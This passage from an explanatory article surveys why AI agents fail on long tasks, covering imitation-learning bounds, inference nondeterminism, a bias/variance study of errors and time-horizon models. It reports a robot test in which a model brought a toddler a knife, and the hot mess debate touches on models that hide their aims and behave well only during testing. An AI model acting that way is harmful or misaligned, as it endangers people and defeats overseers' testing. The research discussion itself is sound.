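Here n is the number of recorded runs, |Π| is the number of candidate rules the learner chooses among, and R is the largest total reward a run can earn. The task length, T, does not appear in the bound. If the only reward is 1 for success at the end, then with a million candidate rules, δ = 0.05 and 14,000 recorded runs, the bound is about 0.01, whether a run has ten steps or ten thousand. If every step can earn a reward, R grows with T, so the bound grows in proportion to T rather than T².

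This requires the learner to use the same parameters at every step. If it learns a separate rule for each step, log|Π| grows with T and the quadratic penalty returns, though DAgger can help here. The penalty can also return if the expert acts partly at random, unless no single action makes much difference to the final result. If none of the candidate rules matches the expert exactly, some error can remain however many runs the learner trains on, and the harm from that error can grow with the length of the task.

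Foster and colleagues tested the theory by training networks to copy other networks. With a simulated walking figure and the Atari game Beamrider, longer runs did not significantly increase the loss. In a simple language task, where the network had to close brackets in the correct order, the loss did grow with length. They think this is because the network being copied has to be more complex to handle longer sequences.

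Language models meet the first condition, since they use the same weights for every token. They probably meet the others less well, because human writers make different choices in the same situation and no network is likely to represent all of those choices exactly. The 2024 result is therefore a good reason not to treat eT² as a law, but it doesn't guarantee that the consequences of a language model's mistakes stay small.

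### Mistaking an action for evidence

All of this assumes that the learner has the same information the expert had. When it doesn't, a different problem can arise, even if the predictions are perfect.

Suppose diseases A and B are equally common in a clinic and have the same symptoms. The doctors see a blood test that identifies the disease, and at each visit they have a 95% chance of prescribing the matching drug. A model trains on the clinic's notes, which record prescriptions and results but leave out the blood test. It correctly learns that a patient who received drug A had a 95% chance of having disease A.

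Now the model writes the prescriptions. Without the blood test, it can't tell which disease the patient has, so it picks either drug with equal probability. If it picks drug A, the notes now contain a prescription for drug A, and the statistics of the training data imply a 95% probability that the patient has disease A. But the true probability is still 50%, because the model's choice did not depend on the patient's blood.

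The patient then returns without having improved, which happens to 30% of patients on the right drug and 80% of those on the wrong one. If the probability of disease A was 50% before the visit, it falls to 27%, which is a good reason to switch drugs. If it was 95%, it falls only to 88%, and the model prescribes drug A again 84% of the time.

Ortega and colleagues call this a delusion in *Shaking the foundations* (2021), because the agent "mistakes its own actions for evidence about the task". The delusion occurs only when a confounder hidden from the model, here the blood test, affects both the recorded actions and the later observations. If the notes included the test result, the prescription would carry no extra information about the disease, so there would be no delusion. Ortega and colleagues accept that many practical domains may not be much affected.

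More notes from the same doctors would not help, because the model already predicts them correctly. The model has to treat its own action as an intervention set from outside, and learn about the patient only from the action's effects. To train a model to do this, developers need to know not only what followed in the record but also what the expert would have done in the model's position, which DAgger's labels provide.

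The text that language models train on must contain many such confounders, because people often write and act based on things they never write down. It is hard to say how much this still matters after post-training, because post-training often uses the model's own outputs, which could teach the model to discount those outputs as evidence.

### Confusing luck with skill

Another way to get good actions from a predictor is to specify a good result. A decision transformer is a sequence model that developers train on records of past runs, each labelled with the reward it received. They then enter a high reward, and the model predicts the actions that go with it.

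This can go badly wrong when rewards depend on chance. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022), by Paster and colleagues, illustrates the problem with a choice between one action that always earns a reward of 1 and two gambles that can win or lose. One gamble is enough to show the effect. Say it pays 5 or −5 with equal probability, and the training data contain 100 safe choices and 100 gambles:

| Action | Reward of 5 | Reward of 1 | Reward of −5 | Average |
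|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe choice | 0 | 100 | 0 | 1 |
| Gamble | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |

Every run in the data that earned 5 was a gamble. A model asked for 5 therefore predicts the gamble with certainty, and this prediction matches the data. But when the model acts on it, it earns 0 on average, whereas it would have earned 1 every time if asked for 1.

A second example is the game Connect Four against an opponent that plays perfectly except for a small chance of failing to block the rightmost column. The first player can always win with perfect play, but the fastest way to win is to stack four discs in that column, which works only if the opponent fails to block. Records of quick wins consist largely of games in which this happened, so a model asked for a quick win will tend to stack discs there, even though the opponent nearly always blocks.

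Labeling each action with its average reward, instead of the reward it happened to get, would solve the problem in the gamble. The gamble's label would then be 0, and no request could make it look better than the safe choice. This is harder in longer tasks, because someone has to work out which part of each result was due to chance.

A milder form of the problem arises when developers train only on successful runs. Suppose one method succeeds 90% of the time, another succeeds 60% of the time, and the original data use them equally. After filtering, 60% of the remaining runs use the better method and 40% use the worse one. A model that copies them succeeds 78% of the time, up from 75% before filtering. It still uses the worse method far too often, because many runs that used that method happened to succeed and so passed the filter.

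### What training on outcomes repairs

Reinforcement learning on outcomes repeats this process on the model's own attempts. The model tries a task many times, a checker scores the results, and the software makes the actions in the better attempts more likely. In the example above, a second round of filtering raises the share of the better method to 69%, and ten rounds raise it to 98%, assuming enough attempts for chance to average out. Real algorithms are more complicated, but they also shift the model toward the better method.

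In principle, this addresses all three problems. The model trains in situations it reaches itself, as in DAgger, but needs no expert to label them. A prescribing model rewarded for curing patients would do better by switching drugs after one fails than by repeating it. Over many attempts, the gamble earns an average of 0, which is less than the safe choice earns.

Acting well can also be easier than imitating well. Foster and colleagues constructed two-step tasks in which the expert's behaviour is too complicated to copy without a very large number of recorded runs. A learner that acts for itself and finds out how good each available action is needs only a few attempts. Adding the same information to the expert's recorded runs does not help. The tasks are somewhat contrived, as Foster and colleagues say of similar ones, and the learner gets more detailed feedback than a single score at the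 end.

Corrêa and colleagues attributed GPT-5's big lead over GPT-4.1 in the 2025 planning results largely to training aimed at reasoning, which often rewards answers that developers can verify. This suggests that the benefit of such training is large in practice.

Developers had already post-trained the models in the Thinkingbox tests, yet in most failed runs the agent still hit a setback and did not recover. One likely reason is that training on outcomes covers only the situations the model met during training. A single score at the end also credits everything the model did in a successful run, including mistakes that happened not to cause failure. If the model never succeeds, there is nothing to reinforce.

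Training that only maximises average reward also does not favour consistent behaviour. The imaginary agents A and B from the first section, one consistent and the other erratic, would earn exactly the same average. The reward may also be a poor measure of what people want, which matters more as models get better at increasing it.

### Controlling robots

Robots are a demanding test of this, because every movement changes what the camera sees next and some mistakes, such as dropping a plate, can't be undone. Many robots still learn by imitation. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the test's creator explains that a person remotely guides the robot through a task hundreds of times, and a model trains on the recordings. He had expected inserting a key and spreading peanut butter to require force sensors, but the company Physical Intelligence did both with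 cameras alone, apparently just by using more demonstrations. So imitation can work well in practice, despite the quadratic bound.

General-purpose language models can now also control robots. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a benchmark from November 2026 in which models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model had five practice episodes per task, during which it could write notes and code. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts, keeping only those files from practice. Across the ten tasks, each model had 100 scored episodes.

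OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of the 100 episodes, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol with 41. Its results varied greatly between tasks. It always succeeded at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart, and every model walked to its goal in every navigation episode. These four tasks seem to account for 40 of Astra's successes, leaving 21 in the other 60 episodes. Across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

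A model's abilities also depend on what it controls. Anthropic found that models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, but could complete real navigation and manipulation tasks when they supervised a controller already trained to move the robot.

Feedback also matters, as expected if the difficulty lies in correcting errors. The Chinese outlet 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports on tests in which researchers removed parts of a robot-control system one at a time. Without feedback on how far each movement had missed its target, success at following instructions fell from 90% to 80%, and the average number of planning decisions rose from 16.7 to 35.6. Without a record of its earlier actions, the system put a block into a box in only two of four layouts, compared with all four when it had the record. In both failures it picked up the block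 but kept repeating the same unsuccessful attempt to place it. Four layouts is a tiny sample, but the failure makes sense, because without the record the system had no information about which attempts had already failed.

The best-known factory result is much higher. Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) announced a new Google DeepMind robot model on November 10, 2026. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) reports that Apollo 2 humanoids running DeepMind's models had a 96% success rate sorting loose metal brackets into containers at Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany. One model tracked the workflow while another controlled the arms and hands.

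This was a proof of concept on one narrow job, and the models were trained for it beforehand. *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (宋, 2026) reports that the head of Apptronik, which makes the robot, credited a few weeks of post-training with a marked improvement and said that performance fell only slightly on the real production line. The companies did not disclose the number of trials, how long the task took or the speed of the line. What they counted as a success also matters, because if the 96% refers to single brackets and errors are independent, a container of 20 would be entirely correct only 44% of the time.

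The same model did worse on some other jobs. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) gives success rates of 93% for closing a toolbox, 75% for taking down a hanging mug and 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. The previous model's rates were 0%, 29% and 0%. The gap between 96% in the factory and 61% in the simulation is weak evidence of which system is better, because the factory robot did one job that developers had trained it to do, while Astra had to do ten jobs in unfamiliar rooms after five practice episodes each.

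*The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by the robot evaluation company Playground, tracks the share of tasks across five benchmarks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time. That share rose from 17% to 25% over a year, and then to 43% in the three months to November 2026. Most of the tasks are still below the 80% mark, and even 80% would be a poor success rate in a kitchen or a factory.

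A model that can describe the right action may also fail to take it. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday scenarios, first as written hypotheticals and then with the models controlling a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the written versions, but they often misinterpreted their surroundings when controlling the robot. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations, and a written test of the same model would have given almost no warning of this. The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so 30% is not an estimate of how often this would happen in a home.

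## Why the same model succeeds once and fails the next time

Claude Haiku 5.5 brought the toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations, with the same weights every time. In principle, fixed weights applied to the same input always give the same probabilities for the next token. Runs differ because the software picks each token at random according to those probabilities, because the arithmetic that produces them varies slightly, and because an agent's tools do not always respond the same way.

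### Random draws and rounding errors

Suppose two tokens could start an answer, one leading to a sound method and one to a flawed method, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. At a temperature of 1, one run in five starts with the flawed method. At 0.5, about one in seventeen does. At 0, the software always takes the likelier token, so every run uses the sound method. If the probabilities were reversed, the model would find the sound method in one run in five at a temperature of 1, and never at 0.

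Even a temperature of 0 usually doesn't make every run identical. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each step, so the order of additions can change a total. If a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1000 + 4 + 4 from left to right, it gets 1000, because each 4 is lost in rounding. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1008, which rounds to 1010.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces most of this variation to how busy the server is. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the routines that add up numbers divide the work differently for different batch sizes to keep the chip fully occupied. The order of additions therefore depends on how many other people are using the server, which a user can't see or control. Given exactly the same batch, the server produces the same output.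 Ordinary language models aren't affected by the unpredictable order in which parallel processors finish when generating text, although this was a common earlier explanation for the variation.

The company asked a Qwen3 model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of 0. It got 80 different responses, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

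Rounding errors can change whether an answer is right, and they matter most when the two most likely tokens are almost tied. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, show a case where "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, while in another "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. They tested four small models at a temperature of 0 under 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. One reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points on a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, which is fewer than three problems, and about 1 point on a set of 500 problems. With 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers, the variation on the competition problems disappeared.

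Engineers can remove this source of variation, but the model then runs more slowly. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the routines so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 texts about Feynman became identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the time to handle 1,000 requests rose from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes the same approach in SGLang, a program for running models. Other changes to the set-up can still alter the output. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) found in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* that switching between two 16-bit number formats did so even on identical hardware.

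A deterministic system, which gives the same output every time it runs on the same prompt, can still be unreliable. If it fails on a prompt, it will fail on that prompt every time, and a slightly different prompt may still give a different result. Determinism turns what Avižienis and colleagues call an "elusive" fault into a "solid" one. The failure is no rarer, but engineers can reproduce it and look for the cause.

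### How small differences become different outcomes

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much an agent's runs differ on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues with tests that check each fix. The study combined three models with two scaffolds and ran each combination ten times at its usual temperature and ten times at 0, making 60,000 attempts in all. The gap between the best and worst of ten scores for the same agent ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to 0 did not narrow this gap. Two attempts at the same issue typically diverged within the first 1% of their text.

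In one example, Qwen3-32B had to change a component that splits results into pages in the web framework Django. Two runs at temperature 0 were identical for 93 tokens. Then one continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file, inserted the new code in the wrong place and broke the program. The second searched a whole directory, examined the code more carefully and solved the problem. A check of the first run's wording at that step alone would have found no mistake.

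Tools also add variation. A search engine may return different results an hour later, or a command may time out. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) notes that such differences can lead an agent to act differently even if the model is deterministic. To separate the two effects, *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) tests agents with ten simulated tools that always return the same response to the same command. Any remaining variation then comes from the model and the computer running it.

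Runs can diverge at more points in some tasks than in others. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate business software, found that scores varied most on complex tasks involving several applications. On one expense reimbursement task, a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another, while a Doubao model scored 0.10 in all three runs. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) also estimates that each step off the usual solution path makes the next step 22.7 percentage points more likely to be off it too.

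Early divergence between a model's runs on the same task does not reliably predict failure. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) ran four models ten times on each of 100 tasks. Llama's runs diverged by the second step in about half of the tasks, compared with 4–6% for Claude and GPT-5. Llama's accuracy was 71.7% on those tasks and 85.8% on the ones where its runs diverged later, but the early-divergence tasks may have been harder. Agreement at the second step was a poor predictor of failure for all four models, scoring between 0.49 and 0.60 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

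### Splitting error into bias and variance

Two models can fail equally often in quite different ways. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measure the difference with a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much individual answers differ from that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

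error-incoherence = variance / error

The ratio of variance to error is 0 if the model makes exactly the same mistake every time and 1 if its errors have no consistent direction. For a set of questions, the ratio is the total variance divided by the total error.

Suppose Model R and Model S each answer a four-option question 30 times and choose the correct option, A, 12 times. When Model R is wrong it always chooses B, while Model S spreads its wrong answers evenly among B, C and D. Each answer becomes a list of four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the rest, and the error is the average squared distance from the correct list. A wrong answer differs from the correct list in two places, so its squared distance is 2. Both models are wrong 60% of the time, so both have an error of 0.6 × 2 = 1.2.

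| Model | A (correct) | B | C | D | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 12 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 40% |
| S | 12 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 1.2 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 60% |

Model R's average answer is (0.4, 0.6, 0, 0). The correct list is (1, 0, 0, 0), so bias² is 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72, and the remaining 0.48 is variance. Majority voting, which takes the most common of many answers, would make Model S right and Model R wrong.

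### What the Hot Mess study found

In summer 2025, Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which were recent models at the time. The tasks came from GPQA (difficult science questions), MMLU (general knowledge), SWE-bench and a set of safety questions, such as whether the model would accept being disconnected. They collected at least 30 samples per question. For GPQA and MMLU, they drew three samples with each of ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt, so the variance includes some sensitivity to the prompt as well as random draws. On SWE-bench, they measured error by which tests each attempted fix passed.

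The most consistent finding is that error-incoherence rises with the length of reasoning or the number of actions. Harder questions tend to require more reasoning, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, splitting them at the median length. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were much more incoherent. Giving models a larger reasoning budget improved accuracy and slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4.

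The effect of size is less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on every group of MMLU questions. Their remaining errors became more coherent with size on the easy groups, but on the hardest group incoherence stayed flat or rose, and the trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, small networks were trained to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the minimum of a mathematical function. Making these networks larger reduced bias much faster than variance, so they learned to aim for the minimum before they learned to reach it reliably.

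Averaging several answers (ensembling) reduced incoherence. With o4-mini on GPQA, variance fell in proportion to 1/E, where E is the number of answers averaged, and bias stayed the same. For Model S, averaging eight answers would cut variance from 0.72 to 0.09 but leave bias², which averaging can't remove, at 0.48, so error-incoherence would fall from 60% to 16%.

A weakness of the incoherence measure is that an excellent model can score as high as a chaotic one. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) shows that when each sample is a single chosen answer, the main version of the formula, which uses logarithms rather than squares, treats all of the error as variance whenever the most common answer is correct. A model that answers a question correctly 29 times out of 30 therefore has an incoherence of about 100% on that question. The squared version, used for Models R and S, gives 97%.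 Adding up the errors before dividing gives such a question little weight when the model does badly on others. But if the model's most common answer were right on every question, its overall incoherence would be near 100% however rarely it made a mistake. The problem should be smaller in the main GPQA results for Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, because those models gave a probability for every option.

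*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that long and short attempts may differ because a short argument can make only a few of the options look plausible, while a long one can support more. If so, the result would reflect the questions rather than the models. This explanation fits multiple-choice questions better than SWE-bench, which has no options to choose from. On SWE-bench too, though, an attempt might be long because something had already gone wrong, so the study doesn't establish that longer reasoning causes the incoherence.

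### Accidents or wrong goals

Hägele and colleagues infer from their results that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of an unintended goal, which some researchers worry about in very capable systems. They give the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down. They argue that variation builds up over a long run unless something corrects it, and that many real-world actions can't be undone. They also argue that very few of the possible processes for generating text or actions would steadily pursue a fixed goal, so developers should not expect to get one without considerable effort.

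RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects to the last argument by quoting Claude Opus 4.5's response that very few possible processes produce grammatical English either, yet language models do. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the study, replied that this was the point, since developers have to work for every useful property. They do, but they are already working hard on long tasks, so the argument gives little reason to expect that work to fail.

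A more important objection is that the share of error due to variance does not measure the total error. RobertM imagined a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, which would be extremely incoherent by this measure, and asked why that should be reassuring. Sohl-Dickstein answered that this would be a much better position, because any unintended goal would vary between copies of the model and over time. Sohl-Dickstein added that companies already work to reduce total error, whereas the study is about what the remaining failures will look like.

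For most users, total error matters more than how it splits between bias and variance. Suppose a model's error falls from 10 to 1 while its incoherence, the share of error due to variance, rises from 50% to 90%. The error due to bias falls from 5 to 0.1, and the error due to variance also falls, from 5 to 0.9. The split still matters for choosing a remedy and for judging whether many copies of a model will fail in the same way at once.

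The study's link between bias and wrong goals is weaker. A model that always gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question probably has a misconception rather than a wrong goal. RobertM makes a similar point about the small imitation networks, whose consistent errors came from a lack of ability. RobertM also objects that the study assumes away models that deliberately hide their aims. Sohl-Dickstein replied that such a model would count as biased because it would consistently bring about an unwanted outcome. That would be true once the model acted on its aims, but if it behaved well during testing, there would be no error to classify.

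Hägele and colleagues believe their tasks involved no serious mismatch between what training rewarded and what people wanted. They worry that where there is such a mismatch, it would come to dominate the error as models improve, so they recommend more research on badly chosen training goals. The prediction about accidents therefore applies only where developers have specified the goal well, which is often difficult.

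Newer models also differ too much for one prediction to cover them all. In the Thinkingbox tests, about 70% of GPT-6 Astra's failed runs were on tasks it never solved in twenty attempts, compared with about 14% for the almost equally accurate Kimi-K3. A model can fail the same task in many different ways, so these shares measure bias only roughly.

After the dispute, Sohl-Dickstein apologised for parts of the blog post that accompanied the study, and the authors revised it to distinguish the makeup of errors from their frequency. They now describe the effect of model size as inconsistent. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the finding about longer reasoning but argues that "incoherence" covers at least three mechanisms, which need different fixes. The study is good evidence that the 2025 models' errors on long tasks varied from run to run, but weak evidence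 about whether much more capable systems will pursue wrong goals.

### When variation helps

Variation is useful when someone can try several times and recognise a good result. In the tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for programming, solved an average of 34.4% of issues per attempt with one of the scaffolds. At least one of five attempts succeeded on 52.9% of issues, but all five succeeded on only 15.5%.

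Randomness can improve a single attempt. With the other scaffold, the same model solved 31.4% of issues at a temperature of 1 and 20.4% at 0. Devstral-2, a larger programming model, did about equally well at 0.2 and 0, so the best temperature depends on the model.

Some tasks need varied output. Someone who asks for ten slogans wants ten different ones, and in games such as poker, a player who never varies becomes easy to exploit. The 2026 paper *Stochastic CHAOS* goes further, arguing against deterministic inference and treating variability as essential to artificial cognition. But software can vary its output even when its arithmetic is deterministic, by drawing tokens at random. If it also records the seed, the number that fixes the sequence of draws, engineers can repeat any answer exactly.

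Variation is a fault when identical cases should get the same treatment, as when two customers make the same insurance claim. It also makes failures intermittent and hard to trace, as *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* notes. A software test can pass one day and fail the next with no change to the code. *SaaS-Bench* recommends letting agents retry or return to a saved checkpoint after a bad start. That works for a draft or a test copy of a database, but an agent that has sent a payment to the wrong account can't undo it by starting a new run.

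## How errors accumulate over long tasks

Starting again costs more as tasks get longer, and every extra step is another chance for a run to go wrong. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, based a well-known argument against language models on this. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer somewhere from which it can no longer be correct, and that these errors are independent. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

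(1 − e)ⁿ.

If each token independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that an output contains no errors is 37% for 100 tokens and 0.7% for 500. LeCun concluded that the problem could not be fixed without a major redesign.

By the same formula, the chance of success falls to 50% after about 0.69/e steps, which is 69 steps for an agent that is right 99% of the time and 693 for one that is right 99.9% of the time. An improvement that would barely show up in a test of single steps therefore lets an agent complete tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success.

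The formula also assumes that no error can be undone. But an agent that writes a faulty line of code can run the program, see it crash and fix the line. If the agent repairs a share r of its errors before they do lasting damage, its chance of success is (1 − e(1 − r))ⁿ. With e = 0.01 and r = 0.9, it completes 500 steps 61% of the time instead of 0.7%. Its chance of success still falls exponentially with the number of steps, but at about a tenth of the rate.

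Trying to fix errors can increase their number, though. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) notes that prompting models to reconsider their answers can make correct ones wrong. If a review fixes half of an agent's errors but introduces errors into 1% of its correct steps, an initial error rate of 1% rises to about 1.5%. A failed test is a much better reason to change a step than a general request to reconsider.

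Another weak assumption is that every step is equally risky. In a task with 990 routine steps, each with an error rate of 0.01%, and ten difficult ones, each with an error rate of 10%, the agent succeeds 32% of the time. Another 990 routine steps would lower this only to 29%, but another ten difficult ones would lower it to 11%. The number of steps is therefore a poor measure of how hard a long task is, which also limits the imitation-learning bounds.

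### Measuring tasks by human time

Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025), with colleagues at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, proposed measuring tasks by how long they take people. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes successfully 50% of the time.

METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, point out that METR had no usable times for 29% of the 228 tasks in the suite they examined, and used an expert's estimate instead. Each AI agent attempts each task several times, and software marks every run as a pass or a fail. A run still passes if the agent makes a mistake and fixes it, so the measure already accounts for agents'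 ability to correct their errors.

METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

p-horizon = h(1/p − 1)^(1/b)

At p = 0.5 the bracket equals 1, so the horizon is h. At p = 0.8 the bracket equals 1/4, so the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon if b is 1, and a sixteenth if b is 0.5.

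METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon measures task difficulty, though people often take it for the length of time an agent can work alone. It adds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A long list of short jobs also doesn't count as a long task. Solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems is a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could share the work.

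A model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length can still do much better on some of them than on others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This puts it between the consistent agent A and the erratic agent B of the first section.

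### Whether the risk falls as a task goes on

Statisticians who study how long patients or machine parts last use a quantity called the hazard. For an agent, the hazard is the chance of failing in the next minute of a task, given that it has not failed so far. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that AI agents have a constant hazard, which would give each agent a half-life, like a radioactive substance. An agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would succeed on 25% of 24-hour tasks and 12.5% of 36-hour tasks. This is LeCun's formula with task length measured in minutes of human time instead of tokens.

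In January 2026, Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows the hazard to change:

P(success) = 2^(−(t/h)ᵏ)

The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls during the task if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Ord reports in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026) that k was significantly below 1 for every model in Hamilton's analysis. The models' values clustered around 0.6, and the value for humans was about 0.37. These results persuaded Ord to drop the assumption that the hazard is constant.

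Curves with the same 50% horizon can give very different 80% horizons. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, a constant hazard gives an 80% horizon of 12 × log₂(1/0.8), or 3.9 hours. The Weibull curve raises the logarithm to the power 1/k before multiplying by 12. METR's logistic curve with b = 2/3 gives an 80% horizon of 12 × (1/4)^1.5, or 1.5 hours.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a 48-hour task |
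|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 3.9 hours | 10 minutes | 6% |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 1.8 hours | 37 seconds | 20% |
| Logistic, b = 2/3 | 1.5 hours | 44 seconds | 28% |

An agent whose hazard rate falls during a task will succeed more often on tasks longer than its 50% horizon, and less often on shorter ones, than an agent with the same horizon and a constant hazard rate. The first agent is more likely to complete a week's work than Ord first thought, but also more likely to fail at a task that takes a person five minutes.

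The average success rate can fall more and more slowly as tasks get longer, even if the hazard never falls within any task. Suppose half of all tasks are easy for an agent, with a half-life of 100 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. The agent succeeds on 75% of one-hour tasks, 47% of ten-hour tasks and 44% of twenty-hour tasks. Going from ten to twenty hours lowers the success rate by only about 3 percentage points, because the agent already fails nearly all the hard tasks at ten hours. A Weibull curve fitted to these averages would have k below 1, even though the hazard is constant within each task.

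Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that METR's curves cannot distinguish these explanations. A logistic curve with b at or below 1 is compatible with a hazard that stays constant or rises within each task, if tasks differ enough in difficulty. Tasks clearly do differ in difficulty, since Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data were either all passes or all fails. If success had depended only on the model and the task's length, they would have expected about 60%.

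Repeated runs provide some of the missing information. If two runs of the same task nearly always have the same result, much of the decline in the average curve comes from differences between tasks. Zhao used the agreement between runs from different batches to estimate k within tasks. The whole confidence interval for k was above 1 for all five of the strongest models in METR's older data, and for three of the five with enough runs in the newer data. This suggests that the hazard rises as a task goes on, the opposite of Ord's revised view.

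That result itself depends on the assumption that the first steps of a long task are as hard as they would be if the task ended there. Zhao tested this by having the small model Qwen3-8B compute chains of numbers, each from the one before. The 24-step tasks were the first halves of the 48-step tasks. In one experiment, the model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task stopped there, but in only 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. For a second model, gpt-oss-20b, the gap between 48-step and 96-step tasks was more than 30 percentage points.

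Most of the effect on Qwen3-8B came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, although these added only 144 tokens. When Zhao supplied the correct result of step 24 and set the remaining steps as a new task, the failure rate fell to roughly that of a short task. These were small models working without tools on artificial problems, so the size of the effect may not carry over to software agents. The experiment still shows that a long task can be harder from early on. Final results alone are usually not enough to distinguish this from a risk of failure that rises as the task goes on.

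The dispute matters for supervision. If the hazard falls as a task goes on, a supervisor could safely pay less attention once a run is well under way. If the average falls only because some tasks are easy, a good first hour mainly suggests that the task is one of those. If the hazard rises, the last hours need the closest attention. METR's data are not enough to tell which is true, and Zhao recommends that testers also record whether each run is still correct at fixed checkpoints.

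### Why 99% horizons are uncertain

The 99% horizons in the table would matter most to anyone who needs dependable work, but they are the least trustworthy. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

Small changes to the logistic curve have large effects on the 99% horizon. Raising b from 2/3 to 1, with the 50% horizon still at 12 hours, moves the 99% horizon from 44 seconds to more than 7 minutes. Ord reports that the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as the logistic curve does, a much bigger gap than in the table, where the two curves happen to give similar answers. Hamilton found that they fit the data about equally well. The Weibull curve gives an absurd result for people, since with k = 0.37 an expert with a 12-hour 50% horizon would have a 99%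 horizon of about half a second.

Agents also fail some tasks for reasons that have little to do with length. In a March 2026 note on its modelling choices, METR observed that models occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy, even though the logistic curve implies almost certain success on them. As one alternative, METR tried capping the success rate at 99.5%, however short the task. In the 12-hour example, this cap alone would cut the 99% horizon from 44 seconds to about 16. With a cap below 99%, there would be no 99% horizon.

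These failures on easy tasks also distort the other horizons. They make the fitted curve shallower, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. METR showed this by changing Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better, and its 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than 2 hours.

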